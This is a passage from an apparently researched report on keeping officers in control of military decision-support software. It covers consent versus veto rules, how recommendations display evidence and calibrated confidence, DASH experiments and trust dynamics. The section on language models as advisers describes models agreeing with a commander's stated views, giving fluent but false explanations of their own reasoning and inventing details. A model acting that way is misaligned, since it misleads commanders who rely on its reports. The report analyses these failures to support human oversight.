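There can also be too little time for anyone to approve a transfer. A missile that appears 15 kilometres away and flies at 300 metres per second arrives in 50 seconds. The Dutch warfare officer described earlier took an average of 33 seconds to answer the ship's computer. If approval took as long, 17 seconds would remain to launch an interceptor and hit the missile.

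### Sorting messages and using force

Whether an officer's silence should count as approval depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. Suppose a system makes 100 proposals to take over work, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. The officer fails to respond to 30 percent of each kind and judges the rest correctly. Counting silence as approval would let 3 wrong transfers go ahead, while counting it as refusal would block 27 right ones.

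| Rule | Right actions delayed | Wrong actions carried out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The officer must consent | 27 | 0 |
| The officer may veto | 0 | 3 |

The veto does less harm only if one wrong action is less than nine times as bad as one delay. It would suit message sorting, because an officer can still find three misfiled messages. Nobody could undo three strikes on the wrong targets, and they would usually be far worse than 27 late strikes.

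Cummings and Mitchell tested a veto over weapons with 12 people, including students, officer cadets and active-duty personnel. Each used one of four versions of the software to supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. In the most automated version, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the participant vetoed the action, which they had up to 30 seconds to do. Chat messages sometimes cancelled a target, and the participant had to notice the message and stop the attack.

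Participants destroyed seven wrong targets in the busy scenario and one in the quiet scenario. Those with the veto made more of these errors than those with the two intermediate versions, even though they answered questions about the current situation best. With only three people per version, the difference in errors was not statistically significant. Cummings and Mitchell suspect automation bias, the tendency to favour a system's output over other evidence. They argue that a veto may be unsuitable for releasing weapons but acceptable for reconnaissance.

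People using the fully manual version also destroyed more wrong targets than those using the intermediate versions, so requiring a person to press the button is not enough to prevent mistakes. An approval screen for a strike should show any recent change to the target's status, and the officer needs enough time to read it.

Responsibility is another reason to require consent. In Miller's account of delegation, the supervisor keeps responsibility for the outcome and the authority that goes with it. An officer who was reading another message while a veto period ran out would be responsible for a strike they had not really decided on. A workload trigger would make this worse by transferring the decision to fire just when the officer was least able to supervise it. When an officer is overloaded, the software should take over routine work and leave strike decisions with that officer or pass them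 to another person.

Defence against an incoming missile is the hardest exception, because waiting for consent could kill the people the system protects. A commander could instead approve the defence in advance, as with a play, by setting which kinds of threat the system may engage, where and when. The limits should also include when the system must stop, such as when an airliner enters the area, and a person should be able to switch it off at any time.

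Even message sorting can affect a decision to use force. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the warning that a target was no longer valid arrived as an ordinary chat message. Software that held it back to relieve a busy officer could have caused a strike on that target without controlling a weapon. Any message that mentions a target, unit or area in a pending attack should therefore reach the officer at once, regardless of workload.

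## How a recommendation shows its evidence and confidence

An officer's consent is a useful safeguard only if the officer can tell a good recommendation from a bad one. To judge a recommendation such as "Strike the northern launcher", the officer needs to know why the software chose that launcher, how likely the choice is to be right and how old the evidence is. But the pace Army leaders want would allow only 72 seconds for each targeting decision, and reading a 250-word explanation at a typical speed of 240 words a minute would take about 62 of them.

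### What the system is doing, why, and what it expects

Jessie Chen and colleagues published the best-known guide to what a system should show, the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, in 2014. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's defence science agency, explains that the model applies Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to the system itself:

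- **Level 1:** what the system is doing, including its goal, its plan and its progress.
- **Level 2:** why it is doing it, including the constraints, risks and trade-offs.
- **Level 3:** what it expects to happen, how likely success is and how uncertain the prediction is.

For a drone search, level 1 might be "send drone 3 to the harbour". Level 2 could add that drone 3 is the fastest drone with a working infrared camera, and level 3 could add that it should arrive in six minutes unless fog slows it down.

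Chen and colleagues suggest that someone in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome, rather than all three levels. Bhaskara pointed out in 2017 that nobody had tested this.

### Experiments with unmanned vehicles

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested the model with people who directed several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, the software recommended a plan and offered a second choice. The recommended plan was wrong in three out of eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence. Participants could catch these errors by comparing the plan with messages they received before each mission.

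Each participant used three displays. The simplest showed only the plans. The second added reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and sensor coverage, in text and in a wheel-shaped graphic. The third also showed uncertainty by making parts of the graphic transparent and adding text, such as a sentence about the unknown effect of fog on speed.

The table gives the rates Bhaskara reports, except those for the simplest display, which are calculated by subtracting the reported gains. The last column is an average of the two rates, weighted 5 to 3 because five of every eight plans were correct and three were wrong.

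| Display | Correct plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected | All decisions correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Showing reasons helped people accept correct plans and reject wrong ones. Showing uncertainty helped almost only with rejecting wrong plans, probably because it pointed people to the weak part of the plan. Neither workload nor response time rose. Even with the fullest display, participants accepted about one in five wrong plans.

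The supporting information in this experiment was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. A real system that mistakes a lorry for a missile launcher will probably repeat the mistake in its reasons. The experiment also never showed uncertainty without reasons, so it doesn't show whether a busy officer could do without them.

Adding more information can also undo the benefit of giving a reason. Bhaskara describes an experiment by Wright and colleagues in which software recommended route changes to people guiding a convoy. People accepted fewer wrong recommendations when the software gave a reason, such as dense fog. When it also showed how old the report was, such as one hour, the improvement disappeared. Wright and colleagues thought the time created ambiguity, since hour-old fog may or may not have cleared. A report's age is more useful when the software also indicates whether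 conditions are likely to have changed.

### Why the workload results differ

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments, about half of them military. Transparency increased workload in two. The others that reported workload results found no change or a fall.

Both increases seem to come from having more to take in. In one experiment, people's eyes rested longer on a display with extra symbols, which suggests more processing but not necessarily strain. In the other, the rise was mainly in ratings of physical demand, and the researchers thought participants had counted the extra reading as physical effort.

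Information about automation reduced workload when it saved people some work. Skraaning and Jamieson gave licensed nuclear operators displays that showed the automation's activity beside the equipment it controlled, and the operators rated their tasks as less complex. In a further experiment, the researchers put information about plant-wide automation on two separate displays. Workload didn't change, but the operators checked less system information and detected fewer deviations in the plant. On a command map, the age of a sighting should therefore appear beside the symbol, where the officer is already looking.

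The choice of measure also matters because a questionnaire covers a whole block of missions, so ten extra seconds of reading at a critical moment would barely affect the score. But in one experiment in the review, people responded more slowly to proposed plans when the system was more transparent.

Twelve of the 17 experiments used non-experts, mostly students or members of the public. Later work tested professionals. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 ship navigators interpret information from an autonomous collision-avoidance system. Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency in this setting affected situation awareness and task performance but not workload. That is encouraging for command staff, although a navigator concentrating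 on one system has fewer competing demands than an officer in a busy headquarters. The workload results don't remove Bhaskara's concern that time pressure or extra work might weaken the benefit of transparency.

### When a displayed confidence is honest

A displayed confidence level, like an estimate of overload, is misleading unless it is calibrated, meaning that about 80 percent of the recommendations marked 80 percent turn out to be right. An accurate system can still be poorly calibrated. If it is right 95 percent of the time but always displays 99 percent, it makes five times as many errors as its display implies.

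Confidence scores that are accurate on average can be far off in particular conditions. In an invented example, software labels 1,000 vehicles, each with 80 percent confidence.

| Weather | Labels marked 80% | Correct labels | Share correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 900 | 747 | 83% |
| Cloudy | 100 | 53 | 53% |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

Overall, the software is wrong exactly as often as the display indicates, but under cloud it is wrong 47 times in 100 rather than the indicated 20. If the enemy prefers to move launchers under cloud, those are the cases that matter most. Designers should check calibration separately for each condition that could affect the system, such as weather, terrain, sensor and type of target.

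Dividing the record this way leaves few examples of rare conditions. A system that is right 80 percent of the time will still get six or fewer right in about one of every eight sets of ten cases. With so few cases, "right in 6 of 10 similar cases" is less misleading than a percentage because it shows how small the sample is. When there are none, "no similar cases" is better than a number taken from easier conditions.

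The record can also be biased. If officers reject a recommendation, they may never learn whether it was right, so the record will consist mostly of recommendations that looked convincing. Units would need to follow up on a sample of the rejected ones as well.

### Machine-written plans in the DASH experiments

The US Air Force has tested machine-written plans in a series of two-week experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software developers watch battle managers at work, build tools for them, and compare the results with those of people working unaided.

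The second experiment, in summer 2025, was about matching weapons to targets. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the software produced ten plans in roughly eight seconds, while staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the software's plans would not have worked, and the errors were subtle. For example, Major General Robert Claude said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that a plan might choose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud.

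The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* is more favourable, reporting that the software was about as accurate as people. In one case, it says, a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. That adjustment would have removed at least two-thirds of the errors, so those errors probably had a common cause. An officer who knew the cause could have watched for it, but a display that showed only "70 percent" would have been little help.

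The number of plans is itself a problem. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need about five hours to check those for a single problem. The software saves time only if it narrows the list to a few options that differ in important ways.

The third experiment, in September 2025, used harder problems, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met that standard.

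Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, gave several reasons for caution. The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems, and people had to absorb about 20 pages of briefing documents and then plan under pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had also cleaned up the spreadsheets and converted the written briefings into a form its software could use. Choosing the best of several tools after the test also makes the result look better, because the winner may have been partly lucky.

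The simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers manually announced effects such as airfield closures, according to Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The 97 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that the tools had overcome the earlier problem with cloud. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

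The comparison also doesn't establish how often an officer using the best tool would catch its invalid plans. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her team a good foundation. Such a plan still needs work, so an interface that prints "80%" beside a plan has to make clear whether the number describes how complete the plan is or how likely it is to succeed.

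In 2026 the experiments moved on to combining tools. U.S. Space Force's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes an event that joined software from the first three DASH experiments. In another DASH experiment in July, a Space Force officer led a crew that worked alongside Air Force battle managers. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, reports that researchers collected workload data there and said it supported the view that the two services face the same difficulty in sorting large amounts of information under pressure.

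Confidence is harder to display when a recommendation combines the output of several tools. Suppose one tool identifies a target, another selects a weapon and a third plans the route. If each has an independent 90 percent chance of being right and the plan needs all three, the plan's chance of being right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. A screen that showed only the last tool's 90 percent would make the plan look much more reliable than it is.

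### What a busy reader needs beside a recommendation

**The age and source of the data.** The most important age to show is that of the fact on which the recommendation most depends. A drone may have photographed a building five minutes ago, while the database entry that calls it a barracks is ten years old. A display should therefore date the building's identity separately from its picture. Before the strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, intelligence staff had apparently missed that the building had been fenced off from a military base between 2013 and 2016, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*.

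The source shown with a recommendation should include how the information reached the system. In their air-combat project, Dideriksen and colleagues report that automatic speech transcription is 90 percent accurate on clear audio but 72 percent accurate on noisy radio from pilots wearing oxygen masks. The display should therefore indicate when a recommendation relies on a transcribed radio call. It should also count three reports that repeat one patrol's sighting as one source.

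A recommendation should appear with the evidence against it. The Navy's TADMUS display listed evidence both for and against its assessment of an aircraft. When there isn't room for both, the evidence against is more valuable, because the commander can already infer from the recommendation that some evidence supports it. The display must also show whether the system found no conflicting reports in the last hour or didn't search for them, since an empty space could mean either.

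An officer who doubts a recommendation needs to know how much worse the next-best option is. If it is nearly as good, a small doubt may justify switching. The alternative should also differ substantially from the recommendation. The same route with a departure five minutes later would probably fail for the same reason.

A recommendation can include a condition that would change it, such as "choose another weapon if cloud covers the target." The officer then knows what to watch for and can see an assumption that they may already know to be false. The software can monitor the condition after approval and alert the officer if it occurs.

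### A short form and a full form

The example below shows one recommendation in two forms. It is 14:05, and the software proposes a route for a convoy carrying ammunition.

| Item | Short form, under high load | Full form, on demand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action | Send the convoy over the north bridge. Decide by 14:20. | Map, departure time, escort, and what happens if nobody decides |
| Reason | 50 minutes faster than the south road | Travel time, fuel and danger on each route, and how much each counted |
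| Confidence | On time in 16 of 20 similar trips | The 20 trips, with separate results for rain, darkness and nearby fighting |
| Key fact | Bridge intact: drone image, 5 hours old | The image, and the source and time of every other fact |
| Against | Patrol reported shelling near the bridge at 13:40 | The full report, other conflicting reports, and how the software treated them |
| Next best | South road | Expected arrival, main risks, and why it ranked second |
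| Would change it | Any damage to the bridge | Other conditions, such as a late departure or enemy movement |

The short form is under 60 words, so an officer can read it in about 15 seconds. Its most important information comes from reading two lines together, which show that the image was taken at about 09:05, more than four hours before the shelling. The image therefore can't show whether the bridge survived, and a sensible officer would send a drone to look again before approving the route. If the software had dropped either line to save space, the officer would have had less reason to check.

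The short form must keep the action, the age and source of the key fact, the strongest evidence against the recommendation and the condition that would change it. It must also include a statement of confidence, even if that is only "untested in these conditions", because a commander could mistake a blank for certainty. The next-best option can be cut to a name and the reason to a phrase, but Mercado and colleagues' results suggest that the reason should not be removed altogether.

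The screen should also show that this is the short form and that the software chose it because the officer seemed busy, so that the officer knows to ask for what was left out. Bhaskara describes a model by Lyons in which a system should share what it has inferred about its user as well as about the task.

This proposed layout still needs testing. People in a hurry often read only the top line, so the layout might fail when officers are under pressure. Putting the evidence against the recommendation next to the approve button might help.

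### Language models as advisers

Language models now do some of this advisory work in Maven. CSIS reports that Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, has said the models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. They can also look for patterns in thousands of detections. Defense One describes a narrower role for Anthropic's Claude, which it says coordinates Maven's other parts and simplifies the operator's tasks but does not directly recommend targets. Even that role can influence a decision, because a model that summarises detections affects which ones an officer reads about.

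Advice from a language model is hard to judge because the model can present a guess as fluently as a confirmed fact, whereas a lieutenant may hesitate when the evidence is thin. The model can also invent a detail, such as a unit's location, that appears in none of its sources.

Ohlund's team saw no such inventions in the third DASH experiment. That is encouraging, but the tools worked from a short set of briefing documents that people had checked, and using such a set is a well-known way to reduce inventions. A live headquarters has far more data, some of it wrong. Ohlund warned that language models may not have learned military jargon and acronyms.

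Linking each claim to its source would help, provided that ordinary software, not the model, copies the source's name and time from the database. The interface could mark or omit any claim without a source. A link shows only that a document exists, so someone still has to check that the document supports the claim.

A model's explanation of its own recommendation deserves the same suspicion. It may be false, or it may be plausible but have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Participants in Mercado and colleagues' experiment could trust the supporting information completely. A well-written but false reason from a language model could make people more likely to accept a wrong plan, so the experiment's 81 percent rejection rate may not apply to language models.

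Language models also tend to agree with views that their users express, partly because people who rate answers during training often prefer agreement. A commander who asks, "They'll cross at the north bridge, won't they?" may get a persuasive argument that they will. If the staff then put that answer in a briefing, the commander's own guess will look like independent evidence.

The model needs the commander's intent, because a plan that ignores it may be useless. But the commander's predictions about the enemy may be wrong, so the interface could withhold them until the model has produced its own assessment. The interface could also submit the same question twice, once with each of two opposing views attached. If the answer changes to match the attached view while the evidence stays the same, the officer should give the model's agreement no weight.

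Readers attach different probabilities to words such as "likely" and "almost certainly", and a model may use them without any record of how often such statements prove correct. As with numbers, staff can check these words against results. If 120 of 200 statements that a model called likely were right, then "likely" from that model means about 60 percent. A model that writes "80 percent" in a sentence needs the same check, because it can write that figure without being right 80 percent of the time.

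Each new model needs its own record. CSIS reports that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, which the company is challenging in court, requires suppliers to remove Claude from their Pentagon products. Staff who had learned what "likely" meant in Claude's output would have to relearn it for the replacement model.

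## How trust in recommendations is built, lost and repaired

Officers' trust in a system depends on more than how often it has been right. Before using it, officers base their trust on what colleagues say about it, what they know of its design and how they feel about automation in general. Once they start using it, a failure usually lowers their trust more than a success raises it.

### Performance, process and purpose

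Lee and See group the grounds for trust into three categories. Performance is what the system does and how reliably it does it. Process is how the system works and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that.

The software that recommended a route for the ammunition convoy has a record of punctual arrivals on similar trips, which is evidence of its performance. An officer understands part of its process by knowing that it calculates travel time from road speeds but ignores reports of shelling, and understands its purpose by knowing that its designers built it for peacetime logistics.

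Trust based on several grounds tends to survive failures better than trust based on only one. If an officer knows only that the software has been right 20 times, the first failure is hard to interpret. An officer who also knows that the software doesn't account for shelling can attribute the failure to that and keep using the software in areas that aren't being shelled.

People can trust a system before they see it perform. Lee and See describe an experiment by Muir and Moray in which a written description of the automation's purpose led people to trust it highly from the outset. A confident introduction from a headquarters or manufacturer could create similar trust in an unproven system.

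Lee and See use "resolution" for how well trust tracks differences in capability. If bad weather made a detection algorithm less accurate and an officer trusted it just as much as before, that trust would have poor resolution. They use "specificity" for trust that distinguishes between a system's functions or between moments. An officer might reasonably trust a targeting system's fuel calculations more than its vehicle labels.

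People rarely work all this out deliberately. They also judge a system by the kind of system it seems to be and by how they feel about it. According to Lee and See, overloaded people tend to interpret new behaviour to fit their existing impressions, often without noticing. The busiest officers may therefore be the slowest to see that a system has become less reliable.

### Disposition, situation and learning

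Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 studies of trust in automation and found three sources of variation. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which varies with culture, age and personality. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as workload, risk and the person's confidence in doing the job alone. Learned trust comes from experience with the system or from what the person has heard about it.

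A tendency to trust automation does not make someone careless in monitoring it. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53 percent of its failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers caught 19 percent. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the automation can do. A headquarters that picked sceptics to review recommendations would not necessarily get better reviews.

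People's experience with other systems also affects how much they trust a new one. Riley found that pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. Most experiments on trust use students, so they may underestimate how readily experienced staff accept a system's recommendations.

### A model of how trust moves

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe trust with two running totals. The total a grows with each success and b grows with each failure. Trust is a number between 0 and 1:

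trust = a / (a + b)

The starting values of a and b represent the person's attitude before using the system. Each success adds a fixed weight to a, and each failure adds a different, usually larger, weight to b. The Beta model is named after the Beta distribution, a probability curve whose shape depends on a and b, with an average of a / (a + b).

Suppose an officer starts with a and b both at 2, a success weighs 1 and a failure weighs 4.

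| Event | a | b | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Ten successes | 12 | 2 | 0.86 |
| One failure | 12 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 24 more successes | 36 | 6 | 0.86 |

Recovery takes so long because the failure triples b, so a must also triple, from 12 to 36, before trust returns to its old level.

Trust also changes more slowly as experience accumulates. After 100 successes instead of ten, the officer's trust would be 0.98, and one failure would lower it only to 0.94. That small drop is reasonable if the system is still as reliable as before. But if the enemy introduces a new decoy and the next five recommendations all fail, the officer's trust would still be 0.82, although the system might now be useless against that decoy.

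If a system is right a fixed share r of the time, trust in the model eventually settles at:

(r × success weight) / (r × success weight + (1 − r) × failure weight)

With the same weights, trust in a system that is right 90 percent of the time ends up at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4), or about 0.69. Trust in one that is right 80 percent of the time ends up at 0.50. Both figures are below the systems' accuracy because they measure trust on a scale from none to complete, not the expected share of correct answers. Giving failures extra weight can be sensible when a wrong recommendation does more harm than a right one does good.

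Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people, most of them young adults, who steered four simulated drones and looked for threats in their images. The drones flagged possible threats with 70, 80 or 90 percent reliability, and people rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For most participants, failures did affect trust more than successes. The model's predictions were typically off by 0.07 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for two older models that Guo and Yang had adapted to use the same information. This accuracy required each person's own ratings for the first ten trials and for every tenth trial after that.

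Some participants' trust did not change as the model predicts. One group's trust rose and fell throughout, while another's stayed low whatever the drones did, and four participants reported almost no trust from start to finish. A military staff could easily include an officer with either pattern.

### What the model leaves out

Guo and Yang acknowledge that their model assumes the system's ability is constant and each result is immediately known to be a success or a failure. Many command decisions, such as holding back a reserve battalion, don't produce such a result. The model also uses a single trust score, so it can't represent an officer who trusts the system in clear weather but not in fog.

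It also treats all failures alike, which people do not. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) showed 75 adults a series of pictures and then asked them 40 times which of two pictures they had seen before. Each time, participants answered alone, saw an automated aid's suggestion, gave a final answer, learned whether it was correct and rated their trust in the aid.

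A wrong suggestion lowered trust more when the final answer was also wrong. It also lowered trust slightly more when the person had been right before seeing it, though this result was only marginally significant. A correct suggestion raised trust more when the person had been wrong before seeing it.

An officer who catches a bad recommendation may therefore lose less trust than one who follows it, even though both have seen the same evidence about the system. Units that investigate only recommendations that ended badly would reinforce this bias. Errors that staff catch in time are equally good evidence of how reliable the software is.

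### Why false alarms and misses do different damage

A system that watches for threats can raise a false alarm or stay silent and miss a threat. The researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which means acting on an alert, from reliance, which in his narrow sense means getting on with other work while the system is silent. False alarms should reduce compliance because they give people a reason to doubt alerts, and misses should reduce reliance because people can no longer be as sure that silence means there is no threat.

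Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each kept a cursor on a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. For three of the four groups, a voice aid warned of system failures, which occurred in half of the 80 trials. One group's aid made no errors, another's gave 32 false alarms but missed no failures, and the third's missed 32 failures but gave no false alarms. Participants knew which type of error to expect.

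| Aid | Alerts that were right | Silences that were right | Correct silences accepted | Response time after a correct alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 93% | 0.41 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 56% | 100% | 92% | 1.69 s |
| Prone to misses | 100% | 56% | 82% | 0.37 s |

As expected, people whose aid missed problems answered alerts as quickly as those with the perfect aid, but they were less willing to accept silence as a sign that all was well.

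False alarms did wider damage. They made people much slower to act on real failures, presumably because people checked the gauge first. They also worsened performance on the tracking task while the aid was silent, even though its silence was always right and nobody needed to check the gauge. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues' *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, an eye-tracking experiment with simulated drones, supports this explanation. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms in that experiment drew attention towards the raw data and away from other tasks.

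Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms harm trust in general because they are so noticeable, whereas people may discover a miss late or never. Participants in their experiment saw on screen after each trial whether they had been right, but a headquarters may never learn that its software overlooked a convoy. Its trust in the absence of alerts could therefore stay too high for months.

Designers can reduce false alarms by making the system less sensitive, but it will then miss more threats, and staff don't notice those errors. A unit could estimate the miss rate by having analysts search a random sample of the images in which the system found nothing and count the threats they find.

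### Errors on easy cases

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports, citing work by Madhavan and colleagues, that people also depend less on an aid when its errors are obvious. In two experiments, people searched for targets with an automated aid. Those whose aid made mistakes on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on hard trials than those whose aid failed only on hard trials. Their overall performance also suffered. Whether the easy errors were misses or false alarms made little difference.

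The tasks that are hard for software differ from those that are hard for people, so an aid that fails a case people find easy may still succeed at one they find hard. People probably assume it will fail both, which would be a fair assumption about a lieutenant. A vision model might label a bus as a missile launcher and still detect a camouflaged radar that every analyst had overlooked. An officer who disregarded the model after it mislabeled the bus would lose its help where it was most useful.

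The remedy from the experiments was to tell people specifically where the aid is weak. A note that the model confuses buses with launchers but has no such trouble with aircraft would let an officer trust its bus and launcher labels less and its aircraft labels as much as before. But an absurd error can also be a sign of a damaged sensor or corrupted data, so staff should rule those out before dismissing the error as a quirk.

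### Repairing trust after a failure

Trust is worth repairing only if it has fallen below the level the system warrants. Sometimes good performance alone restores it. In two driving-simulator experiments in *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), people's trust in an automated car fell after a malfunction and recovered as the car drove on without errors. In the second experiment, trust did not fall among people who had received fuller information about the system beforehand.

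Explaining an automated aid's errors can repair trust, but it can also raise trust too far. In experiments published by Dzindolet and colleagues in 2003, students looked for camouflaged soldiers in pictures of Fort Sill. After seeing an automated aid make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation raised trust and reliance even when they were unwarranted. An explanation should therefore help the officer predict the next failure, for example "labels are unreliable when snow covers the vehicles", and not just make the last one seem understandable.

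Apologies have restored trust in some conditions. In 2015, Robinette, Howard and Wagner ran a simulated office evacuation with 319 people, in which a robot guide made a mistake and later asked people to follow it to safety. An apology or a promise to do better restored trust if the robot gave it when asking people to follow, but not if it came straight after the mistake. Esterwood and Robert later found that after a robot co-worker failed repeatedly, apologies, promises, explanations and denials all failed to fully restore its trustworthiness in people's eyes, and denials were the least effective.

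A targeting display should not include apologies, because they give the commander no information about whether the fault will recur. A notice sent after a failure may be forgotten by the time the commander needs it, so the interface should show what went wrong beside the next recommendation of the same kind.

The best grounds for renewed trust are a corrected fault and evidence that the correction works. The interface could show the old and new outputs for the case that failed, followed by results on new cases of the same kind. The new cases are needed because engineers may have fixed only the one that failed. Even 20 correct answers in 20 new cases leave room for doubt, because a system that is right only 86 percent of the time would get all 20 right about 5 percent of the time.

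The demonstration should also include cases that the old version got right. Bansal and colleagues showed in 2019 that an update can make an AI adviser more accurate overall but make its users perform worse, if the new version errs in cases where they had learned to trust the old one. No one appears to have tested whether commanders respond better to a demonstrated correction than to an explanation alone.

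### Letting operators meet failures in training

Officers can learn about an aid's failures in an exercise, where the failures do no harm. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some saw the aid fail during training, while the others were only told that it might. Those who had seen failures later checked its advice more thoroughly, although still not completely. In a similar task, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with the aid before it failed, and whether this was the first or second failure. They found that failures affected trust and checking more than correct recommendations did.

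If software gets one in 50 recommendations wrong, an officer who sees 40 of them in an exercise has a 45 percent chance of seeing no errors (0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45). Instructors therefore need to insert errors deliberately.

Adding too many errors could create the opposite problem. With the weights used above, an officer who trained for a long time with software that failed once in five recommendations would end up with a trust of 0.50. If the software failed once in 50, the officer's trust would end up at 0.92. Instructors should tell trainees the real failure rate and explain why the exercise contains more failures than they will meet on duty. The inserted errors should resemble real ones and occur in the conditions that cause them, so that trainees learn when to be careful instead of distrusting every recommendation.

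Military and industry leaders often describe training as a way to increase trust. In *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*, Stassis (2026) reports former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall's view that simulations and exercises will be key to increasing operators' trust in semi-autonomous combat aircraft. In *'It's not science fiction'*, Barrett (2026) quotes Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the counter-drone company Epirus, who wants crews to trust such weapons enough to "push that button" when a threat is seconds away.

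Hiatt is right that there is no time to build trust during an attack, though his company would benefit from more trust. An exercise that shows a weapon only at its best would raise crews' trust without making that trust more accurate. Crews also need to see the kinds of drone the weapon can't stop.

### Measuring calibration from behaviour

Researchers can check whether officers accept the correct recommendations by examining their decisions, since questionnaires record only what officers say about their trust. Suppose an officer reviews 200 recommendations in an exercise, and the instructors know which are correct.

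| Recommendation | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 170 | 10 | 180 |
| Wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 182 | 18 | 200 |

The table gives a rate for each kind of mistake:

- Over-reliance (wrong recommendations accepted): 12 ÷ 20 = 60 percent
- Under-reliance (right recommendations rejected): 10 ÷ 180 ≈ 6 percent

The officer misses most of the errors in the recommendations. Comparing only the officer's acceptance rate (91 percent) with the share of recommendations that are right (90 percent) would make the officer's trust look well calibrated.

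If each recommendation is a yes-or-no answer, such as "hostile" or "not hostile", rejecting it means choosing the other answer. Together, the officer and the system are then correct 170 + 8 = 178 times, or 89 percent. Accepting every recommendation would have been correct 90 percent of the time, so the review made the results slightly worse and took up the officer's time.

The review stopped eight errors but also blocked ten correct recommendations. It is still worthwhile if one wrong strike is more than 1.25 times as bad as one late strike (10 ÷ 8). When a recommendation is a choice among many options, such as which weapon to use, an officer who rejects a wrong option still has to find a better one.

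The 60 percent figure is also imprecise because it comes from only 20 wrong recommendations. The officer's long-run rate could plausibly lie between about 39 and 78 percent. Exercises need many more wrong recommendations to compare two officers or two displays, which is another reason to insert them deliberately.

Instructors should check each condition separately, as with displayed confidence. An officer who accepts just as many labels under cloud, where the software is much worse, has poor resolution even if the combined table looks good.

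An officer who accepts a recommendation may have reached the same conclusion independently, so acceptance doesn't always mean reliance. In an exercise, instructors can follow Yang and colleagues and ask for the officer's own answer before showing the recommendation. The clearest evidence of over-reliance is when the officer then changes a correct answer to match a wrong recommendation.

### Trust along the chain of command

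A senior commander may never see the system. A staff officer studies the recommendation and briefs the commander, who decides how far to trust the officer, the software and the combination of the two. Lee and See point out that people can come to trust something through intermediaries, reputation and gossip, without direct contact. They cite an experiment by Bliss and colleagues in which false alarms made people respond more slowly to warnings, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted the effect.

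*TIP* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) extends the Beta model to trust that one person passes to another. In its experiment, 15 pairs of people searched for threats with two drones, one 90 percent accurate and the other 60 percent. In each of 15 sessions, each person worked with one drone and then told their partner how much they trusted it. The partner then updated their own trust in that drone without having used it that session.

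In the model, hearing from a colleague who trusts the drone more than you do adds to a. Hearing from one who trusts it less adds to b. The amount is:

weight × trust in the colleague × difference between the two people's trust in the drone

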